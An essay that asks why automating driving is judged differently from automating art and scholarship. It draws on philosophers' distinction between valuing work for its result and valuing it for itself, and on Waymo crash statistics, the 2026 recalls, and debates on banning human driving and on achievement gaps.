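# Why automating driving is judged differently from automating art and scholarship

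## Work valued for its result and work valued for itself

Many people who would ride in a driverless taxi object to a machine that paints, composes or does research. The usual explanation is that people value driving for getting them somewhere, whereas they value art and scholarship partly for the activity itself. Critics reply that driving is a craft too, that the contrast reflects social class, or that the real issue is lost income. The debate depends on what it means to value work for itself, which philosophers have found hard to define.

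For a commuter who lives 42 km from the office, a taxi fully replaces the drive, and a robotaxi would do as well. Neither would replace running a marathon, although the distance is the same. Runners do not usually care about being at one particular point in space, as the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen remarks in *Games and the art of agency* (2019): "We know because they won't take shortcuts or a taxi." They want to reach the finish line under certain limitations.

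Nguyen draws on Bernard Suits, who in *The Grasshopper* (1978) defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. On this definition, a game needs a goal that one could reach without playing (such as standing on the finish line), rules that forbid the easiest way of reaching it (such as taking a taxi), and a player who accepts the rules willingly. This last condition is the one that matters for automation. Thomas Hurka, in his half of Hurka and Tasioulas's *Games and the Good* (2006), describes a farmer who harvests by hand because he cannot afford a mechanical harvester. The farmer may work as hard as any runner, but he would much rather use the machine. So one cannot tell from effort, or even from skill, whether somebody values the work for itself. It helps more to know whether they would use a machine if they could.

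Outcome value is the value of what work produces, regardless of who or what produced it. Process value is the value of doing the work, or of a person's having done it, apart from the product. The commuter's trip has almost only outcome value, while the runner's has a great deal of process value.

The runner may also want a result, such as a medal or a time under four hours. Nguyen distinguishes achievement play, in which people play in order to win, from striving play, in which they adopt the aim of winning for the sake of the struggle. To show that striving play exists, he imagines a professional offering free racquetball lessons to him but not to his wife, who plays against him. Somebody who cared about winning would accept. He thinks it would be reasonable to refuse, because the lessons would unbalance their games and spoil them. But even a runner who cares only about winning has no use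 for the taxi, because she wants to win a race that she has run. Her result includes the process, which complicates the distinction between valuing work for its result and valuing it for itself.

### Means, ends and where value comes from

Something has instrumental value as a means to something else, and final value for its own sake. Both processes and outcomes can have either kind of value. For example, someone who runs marathons for her health values the process as a means, while someone who hangs a painting because he loves looking at it values an outcome and need not want it for anything further. Nguyen makes the same point about striving play, which people can take up for the activity itself or for what follows from it.

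The claim that art has process value does not imply that art is an end in itself. A hospital that runs painting classes might care about the process only because it helps patients recover, but it would still have no use for a machine that painted their pictures for them. An objection to automating an activity can therefore rest on process value even if nobody values the activity for itself.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) says that intrinsic value is usually described as the value a thing has "in itself", "for its own sake", or "as such". In *Two Distinctions in Goodness*, Christine Korsgaard (1983) argued that phrases like these confuse two questions, how people value a thing and where its value comes from. A thing has final value if people value it as an end, and instrumental value if they value it as a means. Its value is intrinsic if it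 comes from the thing's own nature, and extrinsic if it comes from some other source. In a passage that the blog Dissoi Blogoi (2007) reproduces, she called the familiar pairing of intrinsic with instrumental value "a false contrast", because it sets an answer to one question against an answer to the other.

If the questions are separate, a thing could have final value that is not intrinsic. According to *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999), traditional moral philosophy left no room for this because it equated valuing something for its own sake with valuing it for its internal properties.

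Shelly Kagan supplied the best-known counterexample, the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. The pen once had great instrumental value because it was the means to a great good. It no longer serves that purpose, but people would still prize it today, and they would not prize another pen from the same workshop that wrote equally well. On Kagan's reading, they value the pen for its own sake because of its history. Its value is therefore final, but it is also extrinsic because it depends on the pen's relations to other things and not on its nib or wood.

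*Final Value and Fitting Attitudes* (2016), a post on the blog Philosophy, et cetera, discusses Miles Tucker's objection to the case of the pen. Tucker starts from a common account, on which final value belongs only to things that merit being cared about for themselves. He argues that the pen does not meet this condition. A visitor who is moved by seeing it is presumably moved by emancipation, and cares about the pen for the sake of emancipation.

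The dispute matters less for machine-made art than it seems to. Whether people value Lincoln's pen for its own sake or for the sake of what he did with it, an identical pen from a workshop is no substitute. The same may hold for a picture. Anyone who says that a hand-painted portrait has "intrinsic" value is probably making the kind of claim Kagan makes about the pen, in this case that it matters who made the portrait and how. That is a claim about extrinsic value, and it isn't refuted by the fact that a machine could produce an indistinguishable canvas. *Intrinsic value and intrinsic properties*, a paper on whether the strict concept is still useful in ethics, notes that people often use "intrinsically valuable" loosely, when they clearly mean valuable as an end.

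The pen example does not show that provenance always matters. Matthes notes in the dissertation *Engaging with the Past* that people commonly take things they value for their history to be irreplaceable, and treats this as an assumption that needs examining. Every object has a history, but most histories interest nobody, so a defender of hand-made pictures has to explain why their history matters when a stapler's does not.

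Korsgaard also separates two judgments that are easy to confuse in arguments about machines. One is that a thing is good of its kind, meaning that it has the virtues proper to that kind. The other is that it is a good kind of thing, as people consider friendship and health to be. Someone can grant that a machine can make a good picture and still doubt that machine-made pictures are a good kind of thing to have.

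### Making and doing

The idea that some activities are ends in themselves goes back to Aristotle, who distinguishes making from doing in the *Nicomachean Ethics*. Making aims at a product separate from the activity, as shipbuilding aims at a ship, whereas the end of doing is to act well.

This distinction does not separate the artist from the driver, because Aristotle counts art as making. His word for art covers every skilled craft. He uses architecture as his example and names the sculptor Phidias as a man who excelled in such skill. In his scheme, the sculptor's work, like the shipbuilder's, is done for the sake of the thing made.

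Aristotle draws a related contrast in *Metaphysics* between movements and actualities. Movements, such as slimming, learning, walking and building, are incomplete while they last. Someone who is building a house has not yet built it. Seeing and thinking are actualities, complete at every moment, because whoever is seeing has already seen. Hurka illustrates the contrast with driving to Toronto. The drive aims at being in Toronto and is over once one arrives, whereas contemplation has no such end point and could go on indefinitely. Aristotle lists learning as a movement and thinking as an actuality, which suggests that scholarship will not fit neatly into either class.

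Aristotle thought that when an activity has an end outside itself, the product is by nature better than the activity. Hurka's main argument is that this does not follow, because an activity can aim at an external goal and still get its value from features of the pursuit, such as its difficulty and complexity. Games show this most clearly because their goals are trivial. Nobody needs a ball to be in a hole, so if golf is worth playing, its value must come from the activity itself.

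He offers some deliberately simple arithmetic. Count one unit for each goal that a person achieves other than by luck, and add one unit for every other goal achieved as a means to it. Seven unconnected achievements then come to 7. Now arrange seven goals in a pyramid, with four small ones serving two middle ones and the two middle ones serving one at the top. The four at the bottom count 1 each, the two in the middle 3 each, and the one at the top 7:

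4 × 1 + 2 × 3 + 7 = 17

The ten extra units come from the relations of means to ends, and none of them depends on what the top goal is. Reaching the same goal by pressing a button might be worth a single unit. On this model, automation does not change the outcome but removes most of the achievement. The top goal must still be reached, though. A person who goes through the same steps and fails at the end through bad luck has done something less valuable, so the result is more than an excuse for the activity.

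It is unclear how much the arithmetic can support, because it counts complexity as valuable in any activity, and a driver crossing an unfamiliar city at rush hour has subordinate goals too. Hurka also admits that some readers will deny that difficulty makes an evil project any better, and he allows them to restrict the claim to activities with good or neutral aims. I think most readers would concede that he does establish the modest point that an activity with an external goal can have value beyond that goal.

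The philosopher Kieran Setiya applies the old contrast to the midlife crisis. He calls an activity telic if it aims at an end point that completes it, and atelic if it does not. In a podcast interview that Hooton (2016) reports in *The philosophy behind the mid-life crisis and how to avoid having one*, his telic examples are walking home and conducting the interview, and his atelic ones are going for walks and chatting to philosophers. He worries about high achievers whose projects give their lives meaning, because completing each project removes a source of that meaning. Time with friends is different, he tells MIT News in *How philosophy can solve your midlife crisis* (2017), because nobody could complete the project of hanging out with them.

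Setiya contrasts walking home with going for a walk. The walker's legs may move the same way in both cases, and only the description of what the walker is doing differs. A machine can get somebody home, but it cannot go for a walk on their behalf. The same distinction applies to painting a particular portrait, which ends when the portrait is finished, and painting in general, which does not end there. It also applies to driving to Toronto and going for a drive. Hurka finds it plausible that one activity can be a movement under one description and an actuality under another, though he doubts that Aristotle would have agreed. If this is right, whether driving or art is worth doing for itself can depend on how the activity is described.

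The telic test alone doesn't show whether people value an activity for itself. MIT News describes atelic activities, which have no built-in end, as things people enjoy for their own sake, but keeping watch over an empty car park is atelic and few people love it. Climbing a mountain is telic because it ends at the summit, yet climbers who could take a helicopter climb anyway.

### Hiring someone else, and the result machine

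One possible test of whether a piece of work has process value comes from economics. In *Economics of Household Production* (1934), Margaret Reid distinguished unpaid work in the home from leisure. She counted as production those activities that "might be replaced by market goods, or paid services" if income, market conditions and personal inclinations allowed the household to delegate them. Economists call this the third-person test, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis still uses it to decide what belongs in household production. Cooking, cleaning, gardening, child care and the travel they involve count because people pay others to do them. Watching television counts as leisure because nobody would pay someone else to do it for them.

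For automation, Reid's test needs an added condition, that one could hire someone to do the job *with no loss*. Child care passes the original test because parents hire nannies, but few parents would say they would lose nothing by handing over all of it. Gardening passes too, yet plenty of people who could afford a gardener prefer to do it themselves. So an activity that passes has a result somebody would pay for, but the process may also be valuable. Failing the test is more informative. It makes no sense to hire someone to run my marathon for me, which is good evidence that the value lies in running it myself.

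The test's second weakness, which matters more for art, is that its third person is human. A patron who commissions a painting has shown that she does not need to paint it herself, but not that she would be equally content if no human painted it.

In *The Experience Machine*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagines a tank in which electrodes could give a person any experience, such as the feeling of writing a great novel. He expects most people to refuse to plug in for life, and concludes that they care about more than how life feels from the inside. Because they may care about what sort of people they are, he then imagines a transformation machine that makes them whatever they would like to be. He adds a result machine, "which produces in the world any result you would produce", in case they want to make a difference to the world. He is most disturbed that all these machines live people's lives for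 them.

The result machine is the most useful of these thought experiments for understanding automation. Its output is assumed to be as good as the person's own, so objections about clumsy or dangerous machines don't apply. If a painter would still rather paint the picture than have the machine produce it, the reason must have to do with the process of painting.

Nozick spent only a few sentences on this thought experiment, and it relies on people's guesses about what they would choose in a situation nobody has faced. *Robert Nozick, Utility Monsters and Experience Machines* (2019), a post on the economics blog Conversable Economist, questions whether people would shun even the experience machine as reliably as Nozick supposes. When Nozick returned to the subject in 1989, he advised readers who would plug in to notice whether their first impulse had been to refuse. That is a fair request,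 but an impulse that weakens on reflection is not strong evidence.

Nozick's test is about whole lives. Someone who would be horrified to let a machine produce everything she would ever have produced might let it drive her to work without regret, so the test is useful only if it is applied to each job separately.

The hardest problem is how to describe the result. The machine can supply the result if it is a canvas with certain marks on it, but not if it is a canvas that Ana painted, just as a workshop could not supply a second pen that Lincoln used. The same problem arose with the runner whose goal was to have won a race on foot. People who disagree about machine art may agree about the value of everything involved and differ over what they count as the product. It is clearer to describe the result without mentioning who made it, and to count the value of Ana's having painted it as process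 value.

### Value for the worker, the recipient and society

Work can have process value for the worker, the recipient or society, and the tests for it can give different results for each. For the worker, it may be enjoyment of the work, which economists call a process benefit, or the rewards internal to what Alasdair MacIntyre calls a practice, a cooperative activity with its own standards of excellence. For the recipient, who does none of the work, it can only come from the fact that a person did it or from dealing with that person along the way. Society may want the activity to continue because it keeps a skill or tradition alive, or because it admires people who do difficult things well. Hurka points out that Canada has named hockey players to the highest level of the Order of Canada, and he takes such honours to express a judgment that excellence is good apart from any pleasure it gives.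 A sceptic could say that the honours reward entertainment and national prestige, which are outcomes.

A taxi passenger values the ride mainly for its result. She has already hired someone else to drive, which answers Reid's question of whether another person could do the work for her. If a machine took her to the same door at the same time, she would lose at most a conversation, which not every passenger wants. Society's interest is also largely in results, namely safe roads and moving traffic. It is harder to say whether drivers value the work for its result or for itself. If a machine did the driving and they kept the fares, some would still miss driving, but how many would, and how much, is an empirical question.

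When a magazine commissions a drawing for an article on pensions, the editor needs something that fits the page and arrives on time. If a machine's drawing is as good, the editor may lose nothing by using it, and most readers will never ask who made it. The illustrator might still feel cheated, even if she were given both the fee and the finished drawing, because she would miss the afternoon of working out how to depict pensions. The two could therefore disagree about whether anything had been lost. Society has a less direct interest. If illustrators learn their trade on jobs like this one, fewer such jobs may mean fewer people who can draw well later, which would matter even to those who care only about drawings.

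If the same illustrator paints a friend's portrait as an unpaid birthday present, hiring somebody else to paint it would defeat the purpose. Even if the result machine made an identical canvas, the friend would have reason to be disappointed on finding out. Philosophy, et cetera's *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) describes how mementos connect people to someone they care about, and how people value that connection in its own right. The painter would also lose the hours spent looking closely at a face she is fond of. Society has almost nothing at stake. She uses the same skill and brushes as she did for the magazine, so the extra process value comes from the relation between the two people, not from the fact that painting is an art.

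Most jobs have both kinds of value, and an important result tends to draw attention away from the value of the work itself. Hurka writes that when a farmer who works by hand brings in a crop, the good of feeding his family can distract from the value of the work in itself. The two values also interact. Hurka borrows Derek Parfit's example of someone who spends a lifetime working to preserve Venice. If Venice survives because of those efforts, that person's life has gone better, partly, Hurka thinks, because Venice was worth saving.

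This complicates the idea that people can carry on with any activity they love after machines have taken over the job. Hurka argues that if pressing a button produced food and cured disease, people could still go through the procedures of farming and medicine, and the difficulty would still give those procedures some value, but they would lack the further value of feeding or curing someone. A doctor in that world would be somewhat like the runner, doing something hard whose result nobody needs, though unlike the runner, the doctor would not have chosen that position.

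## The view that driving is worth only its result

If passengers only want to arrive and drivers only want the pay, a machine that drives equally well takes nothing valuable out of the work. The American media theorist Douglas Rushkoff holds a version of this view. In *Artificial Creativity* (2024), he writes that it is "no crime against humanity" to replace most cab drivers with autonomous vehicles. He says nearly all Uber drivers drive for the money, not because they enjoy it, and he thinks they would rather be playing softball or making music.

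He accepts this only if the machines do not pollute or create even more work, and if society lets people enjoy its wealth "without necessarily contributing to the industrial economy". He does not extend the same permission to music. He argues that music conveys meaning from one person to another, so there has to be somebody at the other end.

Wolters Kluwer's *Self-driving Culture*, a 2021 essay from a blog on copyright law, supports automating driving. Its author, who lives in the United States without decent public transport, would happily hand over driving entirely and would feel safer with fewer humans behind the wheel. The essay cites an estimate that self-driving cars will save 350,000 lives a year, but notes that some research casts doubt on the size of the benefit. The author is much more worried about machines that replace journalists, novelists and composers, because books and music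 help to change societies and machines that made them would control part of that change.

This worry is mostly about outcomes, namely that writers will lose their living and that machines will steer politics. Both could happen even if nobody valued writing for itself. The essay therefore supports the claim that people value driving for its result, but gives less support to the other half of the usual explanation, that people value art for the activity.

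Neither writer sets the argument out formally, but it comes to something like this:

1. Passengers and shippers pay for arrival, and do not mind who or what does the driving.
2. Most people who drive for a living do it for the pay.
3. A machine that crashes less often than human drivers saves lives.
4. So replacing human drivers with such a machine saves lives and loses nothing that people value in the work itself.

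### What passengers and drivers want

Many passengers already behave as the first premise implies they would. Waymo opened its robotaxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and by November 2026 it operated in 15 US cities (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). That October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, after carrying hundreds of thousands of riders there earlier in the year (Waymo, 2026, *From the road*).

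Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about a third of them in Phoenix. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in September, or about 51,000 a day, based on figures from the California Public Utilities Commission. The September total was 50% higher than a year earlier, although rides over the whole quarter fell 3% from the previous quarter.

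Driverless freight started later, in spring 2025, when the company Aurora began hauling goods between Dallas and Houston with nobody at the wheel. Within weeks, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the truck maker's request. A shipper has even less reason than a passenger to care about the driving, since the shipper isn't in the truck.

The rides show that people will hire a machine to drive them, which Reid's third-person test left open. But passengers may be paying for more than arrival, such as a quiet car, a low fare, or help getting a suitcase to the door. These are still results, and a robotaxi can do better than a human driver on some and worse on others. The first premise still holds if "arrival" means everything the ride delivers, but it covers only people who pay for transport, not motorists who drive for pleasure.

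Rushkoff offers no evidence for the second premise, and drivers' accounts of their work are more mixed than his remark about softball suggests. Even if he is right about why people take the job, they may get something else from it. Most illustrators would also stop taking commissions if nobody paid them, but few people conclude that drawing is worth only its result. A better test is whether drivers would give up the driving if they could keep the fares.

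In practice, drivers replaced by robotaxis would not keep the fares. The second premise therefore helps the argument less than it seems to, because if drivers work only for money, robotaxis take away their only reason to work. Rushkoff's condition that the wealth be shared is meant to address this. Without it, his argument gives drivers no reason to welcome the change. The unions that oppose robotaxis doubt that anyone will meet the condition.

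Rushkoff also doubts that machines remove labour. An AI may take a driver's job, he writes, but it relies on many people to mine metals and label data, so the work moves to less skilled jobs. Robotaxis also need human help when they get into difficulty. Waymo's remote staff helped them 161,824 times in California in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard, or about four times for every 100 rides. If Rushkoff is right about where the work goes, some former drivers may end up in jobs they like less than driving.

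### Whether robotaxis crash less

Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data to test the third premise. The most useful independent study comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 with about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same areas. They left out freeways, which Waymo's driverless cars did not use in those years.

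The main difficulty is that robotaxi companies and ordinary motorists report different crashes. Until 2025, federal rules required the companies to report even trivial contact, whereas motorists do not report roughly half of their crashes to the police. The researchers read the account of each robotaxi crash to judge whether a reasonable person would have reported it if the car had no expensive sensors or famous name. When they were unsure, they counted the crash. Of 736 crashes from several companies, they kept 159, and 64 of these involved a Waymo car with no driver.

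That comes to 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). The rate of crashes that injured someone was 81% lower (68% to 89%). In seven of the 64 crashes, the record did not show whether anyone was hurt. If all the unclear cases on both sides involved injuries, Waymo's injury rate would still be about 75% lower.

The study depends on judgments about brief and partly redacted accounts, which Teoh and colleagues call perhaps its main limitation. As a check, they looked for mentions of police involvement in the federal records. They found them for 68% of the crashes they had judged reportable and 16% of those they had judged not reportable, so their judgments seem reasonable.

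The results also vary by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is very weak evidence because it is based on two crashes.

Waymo's own comparison covers all 271.3 million miles. For human drivers, the company uses police records from the counties where it operates, gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, and adjusts the count of injury crashes upwards because about 32% go unreported. Like the IIHS researchers, it leaves out freeways.

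| Source | Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues | Serious enough to report to police | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |
| Teoh and colleagues | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |
| Waymo | Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% lower |
| Waymo | Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% lower |
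| Waymo | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% lower |

The two sources give similar percentages for injuries but different figures for how often human drivers injure people. The gap is widest in San Francisco, where Waymo's human benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS figure is 1.27. Waymo's adjustment for unreported crashes and its extra weight for busy districts explain part of the gap. Neither choice is unreasonable, but they greatly affect any estimate of how many crashes robotaxis have prevented.

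Waymo's employees have also published their methods in journals. The latest peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles and sorts crashes into eleven types. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) uses no mileage data. It compares the mix of crash types for automated driving systems (ADS), across all the companies in the federal records, with the mix for human drivers. Its results are consistent with those of Kusano and colleagues, although the mix of crash types cannot show whether the total number of crashes has fallen.

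None of this yet proves that robotaxis prevent deaths. Waymo's cars had no fatal crashes in the IIHS study, but human drivers would be expected to have only about one in 50 million miles. If the cars were exactly as deadly as human drivers, there would still be roughly a one in three chance of seeing none. Waymo says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant comparison of fatal crashes. Even so, the fall in serious injuries makes it fairly safe to infer that robotaxis save lives.

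Critics disagree about whether average human driving is the right standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, so a machine could beat it and still be worse than a careful driver. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard far too low. The head of the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) complained instead that people expect autonomous vehicles to be flawless while "quietly accepting" the human record (GHSA, *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*). For the third premise, the average is the right comparison if robotaxis replace drivers of all kinds. If they mostly replace sober professionals, the benefit is probably smaller. Waymo says there are no public data for comparing its cars with human taxi drivers.

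The crash comparison also depends on where the cars drive. Analysts object that Waymo's cars travel only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with a speed limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the crashes involving human drivers. Waymo's main cities also get little or no snow.

In 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes, the Waymo was empty, which lowers the injury rate. But empty cars also add traffic. Hubbard found that 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California in the third quarter of 2026 were driven without a rider, so its cars drove about 1.9 miles for every mile with a passenger. At that ratio, if the human trips they replaced involved no empty driving, the 68% reduction in reportable crashes would shrink to about 40% per mile with a passenger, which is still a substantial improvement.

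### From a crash rate to injuries avoided

Waymo's figures for injury crashes can be turned into an estimate of the number avoided. The difference between the two rates is 3.77 − 0.67 = 3.10 crashes per million miles, and its cars had driven 271.3 million miles:

3.10 × 271.3 = 841

So human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 841 more crashes that injured someone. The number of people injured is probably higher, because some crashes injure several people, but the federal records give only the worst injury in each crash.

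The result depends heavily on the human benchmark. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the human rate would be about 2.56 and the number avoided about 514. With the IIHS rate of 1.49, the number avoided would be about 220. This last calculation is deliberately unfavorable to Waymo, because it compares all the injuries the company reported with only the human injuries in police records. Even so, a benefit of that size would be hard to dismiss.

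Extending the calculation to all traffic would be a mistake. The rates count vehicles in crashes, not crashes, so a collision between two human-driven cars counts twice. This hardly matters for a small fleet whose cars seldom hit each other, but if robotaxis replaced every car in a city, the calculation would count many avoided collisions twice.

### Freeways and the recalls of 2026

All of these comparisons leave out freeways, and regulators intervened over freeway driving in 2026. In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 robotaxis because their software could not recognise freeway construction zones and ramp closures, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). Cars had driven into closed zones in San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo had already stopped using freeways, and it returned to them at the end of July.

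On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Three of its cars had entered a construction closure on Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on Highway 280. Waymo told Paoletto that the Highway 101 incidents caused no collisions or injuries. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the company then suspended freeway rides in every market.

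Two more recalls followed the same month, covering all 4,488 of Waymo's vehicles. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars that failed to stay stopped for police hand signals, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo was still working on a remedy for the freeway problem when it announced the recalls, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

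The recalls are consistent with the crash statistics, because a fleet can have few crashes per mile on city streets and still handle freeway roadworks badly. But they point to a risk that an average crash rate doesn't show. Unlike one human driver's misreading of a closure, a fault in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once. The head of IIHS said in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that federal data collection is not good enough for continuous monitoring of a large-scale expansion.

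These objections are about how well robotaxis drive, and better software would answer them. They are reasons for regulators to limit where robotaxis drive, but they aren't reasons to think that anything is lost when a machine drives well.

### Whether people should still be allowed to drive

If driving is worth only its result and machines produce a better one, there seems to be little reason for people to keep driving. The philosophers Robert Sparrow and Mark Howard reached this conclusion on safety grounds in their 2017 paper *When human beings are like drunk robots*. They argue that selling driverless vehicles is unethical until the vehicles are safer than human drivers, and that human driving should be illegal once the vehicles pose less risk to third parties.

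Their title draws an analogy with drunk driving. The law forbids drunk driving because it endangers other people when the driver could have stayed sober or found another way home. If a machine is much safer than a sober person, anyone who insists on driving sober also exposes others to an easily avoidable risk.

The argument depends on the risk to people outside the car, for which the evidence is more limited. Waymo reports 93% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians and 86% fewer that injure cyclists. The IIHS study counted one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, too few to confirm this. Its interval for cyclists runs from 62% below the human rate to more than three times the human rate. The data also don't cover freeways or snow. Even someone who accepts Sparrow and Howard's principle would not yet have grounds for a general ban.

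Julian Müller and Jan Gogoll replied to this argument in 2020, denying that a ban follows simply because machines have become safer. Societies allow many activities that put others at some risk, such as keeping large dogs, and do not forbid each one as soon as a safer substitute appears. They also consider the size of the risk and what people would lose by giving up the activity.

How serious the risk of human driving looks depends on whether one considers a single driver or a whole population. By the IIHS rates, someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would be in an injury crash about once in 67 years at the average human rate, and about once in 360 years at Waymo's. For one careful motorist, this looks like a small risk that a free society might tolerate. Among a million such motorists, the difference is about 12,000 vehicles in injury crashes every year, which looks more like a problem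 that governments ought to solve. Most drunk drivers also get home without hurting anyone, and few people regard that as a reason to allow drunk driving.

People who don't value driving itself could still oppose a ban on human driving because they cannot afford a new car, live where robotaxis do not go, or distrust the companies that would control their movements. Most of these objections would fade if robotaxis became cheap, trustworthy and available everywhere. Someone who would still object because they enjoy driving or take pride in doing it well believes that driving has process value. They can accept the first premise for taxis and freight, but not for their own car.

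## The view that making art is worth doing for itself

A driver who would resent a ban on driving because she enjoys it values driving for more than getting somewhere. People who object to machine-made art usually claim that making art has value beyond enjoyment. They say that painting or composing benefits the artist in a way nothing else could, and that a picture is worth more to viewers because a person made it. These claims are independent, since painting could benefit a painter whose work nobody sees, and a picture could be worth more for having a human maker even if she hated painting it.

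### Goods that only the maker can have

The usual starting point for the claim about makers is Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981). MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a clever child who doesn't want to learn it but does want sweets, so he offers some for playing and more for winning. As long as the child plays only for sweets, it has every reason to cheat. MacIntyre hopes the child will in time come to value what chess itself offers, such as a kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination, and cheating would then deprive the child of what it plays for.

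Sweets, money and fame are external goods, because there are many other ways to get them. The skill and imagination that come from playing chess are internal goods. People can gain them only by playing chess or something very like it, and those who have never played are poor judges of them. MacIntyre calls an activity a practice if it is complex and cooperative, and if people gain internal goods by trying to meet its standards of excellence. Over time, a practice also extends what people can do and their idea of what is worth doing.

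"Bricklaying is not a practice; architecture is," MacIntyre writes. He draws the same distinction between planting turnips and farming, and between throwing a football well and the game of football. In each pair, the first is a task within the second. Painting and music are practices, and he finds two sorts of internal good in portrait painting, the excellence of the work and the life of a painter. A machine might supply excellent portraits, but it cannot live that life for anyone. If a machine takes over a portrait commission, someone else receives the fee, but no one gains the internal goods the painter would have had.

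A bricklayer could fairly object to having his work classed as a task rather than a practice. Bricklaying has standards, a long history, and probably satisfactions that only bricklayers know. If the distinction between practices and tasks partly follows the prestige of the job, it does little to explain why people mind automating some jobs more than others.

A 2026 essay proposes a rule for using AI based on MacIntyre's idea. It separates standards that one can meet in only one way, such as correct spelling, from those that one can meet in countless ways, such as a persuasive argument or a beautiful melody. Software that handles the first sort is "tool AI", and software that handles the second is "substitutive AI". This distinction is independent of the more familiar one between automation, in which a machine does a person's job, and augmentation, in which it helps the person do it. Software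 that writes a draft for a student to edit helps her, but on this view it also replaces the choices that would have taught her something.

As a test, the essay also proposes hiding the finished work behind a curtain and asking the maker how she tried to make it good and where in the work that shows. Someone who pasted a professor's question into an AI system and printed the answer would have nothing to say. The test is a reasonable check on whether a person did the thinking, but artists who work by chance or instinct and could not explain their best passages would also fail it.

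### Achievement gaps

Internal goods are hard to compare between jobs, so some philosophers ask instead what a worker has achieved. Gwen Bradford defines an achievement as a difficult process and the product it brings about through competence rather than luck, so winning the lottery doesn't count. Her account, like Hurka's arithmetic of nested goals, makes the value of a result depend on how someone reached it.

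John Danaher and Sven Nyholm use a modified version to argue that automation opens "achievement gaps" at work. They hold that an achievement is greater if the output is more valuable, if the person did more to cause it, if it took more effort, time or training, and if the person took on the task voluntarily. When a machine replaces a worker entirely, the worker loses all the achievements that went with the job. Danaher and Nyholm are more interested in people who keep their jobs and work alongside machines.

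Some of these people maintain the machine. Danaher and Nyholm compare them to a touring musician's road crew, who make the concert possible but do not perform in it. Others carry out the machine's plans, like a warehouse worker who walks the route an algorithm has chosen. Supervisors have the strongest claim to the result because they still decide what to make, but even their claim may be weak. DeepMind's program AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, found its own strategies, and its designers could not take credit for particular moves. An art director who asks an image model for fifty covers and picks one is in a similar position.

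Parmer points out that AlphaGo's designers achieved something remarkable by building a machine that could beat Lee, even though they did not beat him themselves. So automation can replace one achievement with another, and whether there is a gap depends on who gets the new one. Few of the illustrators who lose commissions will be building image models, so the new achievement will mostly belong to other people.

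Danaher and Nyholm also see this problem outside art. One of their examples is the Uber driver, who no longer has to find passengers or plan a route because the app does both. If they are right, automation had already removed part of the achievement from taxi driving while people still drove the cars. Their theory gives a reason to regret some automation, but does not by itself explain why people would regret it more for painters than for drivers.

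### Work that nobody finishes

Jared Parmer argues that achievement doesn't explain what makes work most meaningful, because people can achieve only what they can complete, and the most meaningful work can't be completed. For example, a philosopher can finish a book on Kant but can't finish doing philosophy, and a nurse can see one patient through surgery but can't finish caring for people.

This resembles Setiya's distinction between telic and atelic activities, but Parmer thinks the lack of an end point is not enough to keep an activity meaningful for a lifetime. Aimless strolls have no end point, but they get repetitive. So does sudoku if the rules and solving techniques never change, because a good solver eventually masters them all. On his view, work stays meaningful because people revise its standards as they go. A painter might try for one effect, learn from the attempt that another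 was more worth having, and aim for that next time.

On this view, the finished canvas matters because it is a stage in something larger. Parmer thinks that those who value achievement have this backwards and that their view has an odd consequence. Suppose a machine could take over a researcher's fully specified task in developing a cancer treatment. If her achievement matters in its own right, there is at least some reason to leave the machine off so that she can keep achieving.

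That sounds odd when patients are waiting for the treatment, but normal when a mountaineer turns down a helicopter. Parmer's example therefore counts against keeping people in jobs for the sake of their achievements, but achievement can still be a reason to climb or to paint. His own view has trouble explaining the case of a painter who thoughtfully revises her aims for forty years and never paints anything good. She seems to have missed something important, but it is hard to say what if finished pictures get their meaning only from the activity of painting.

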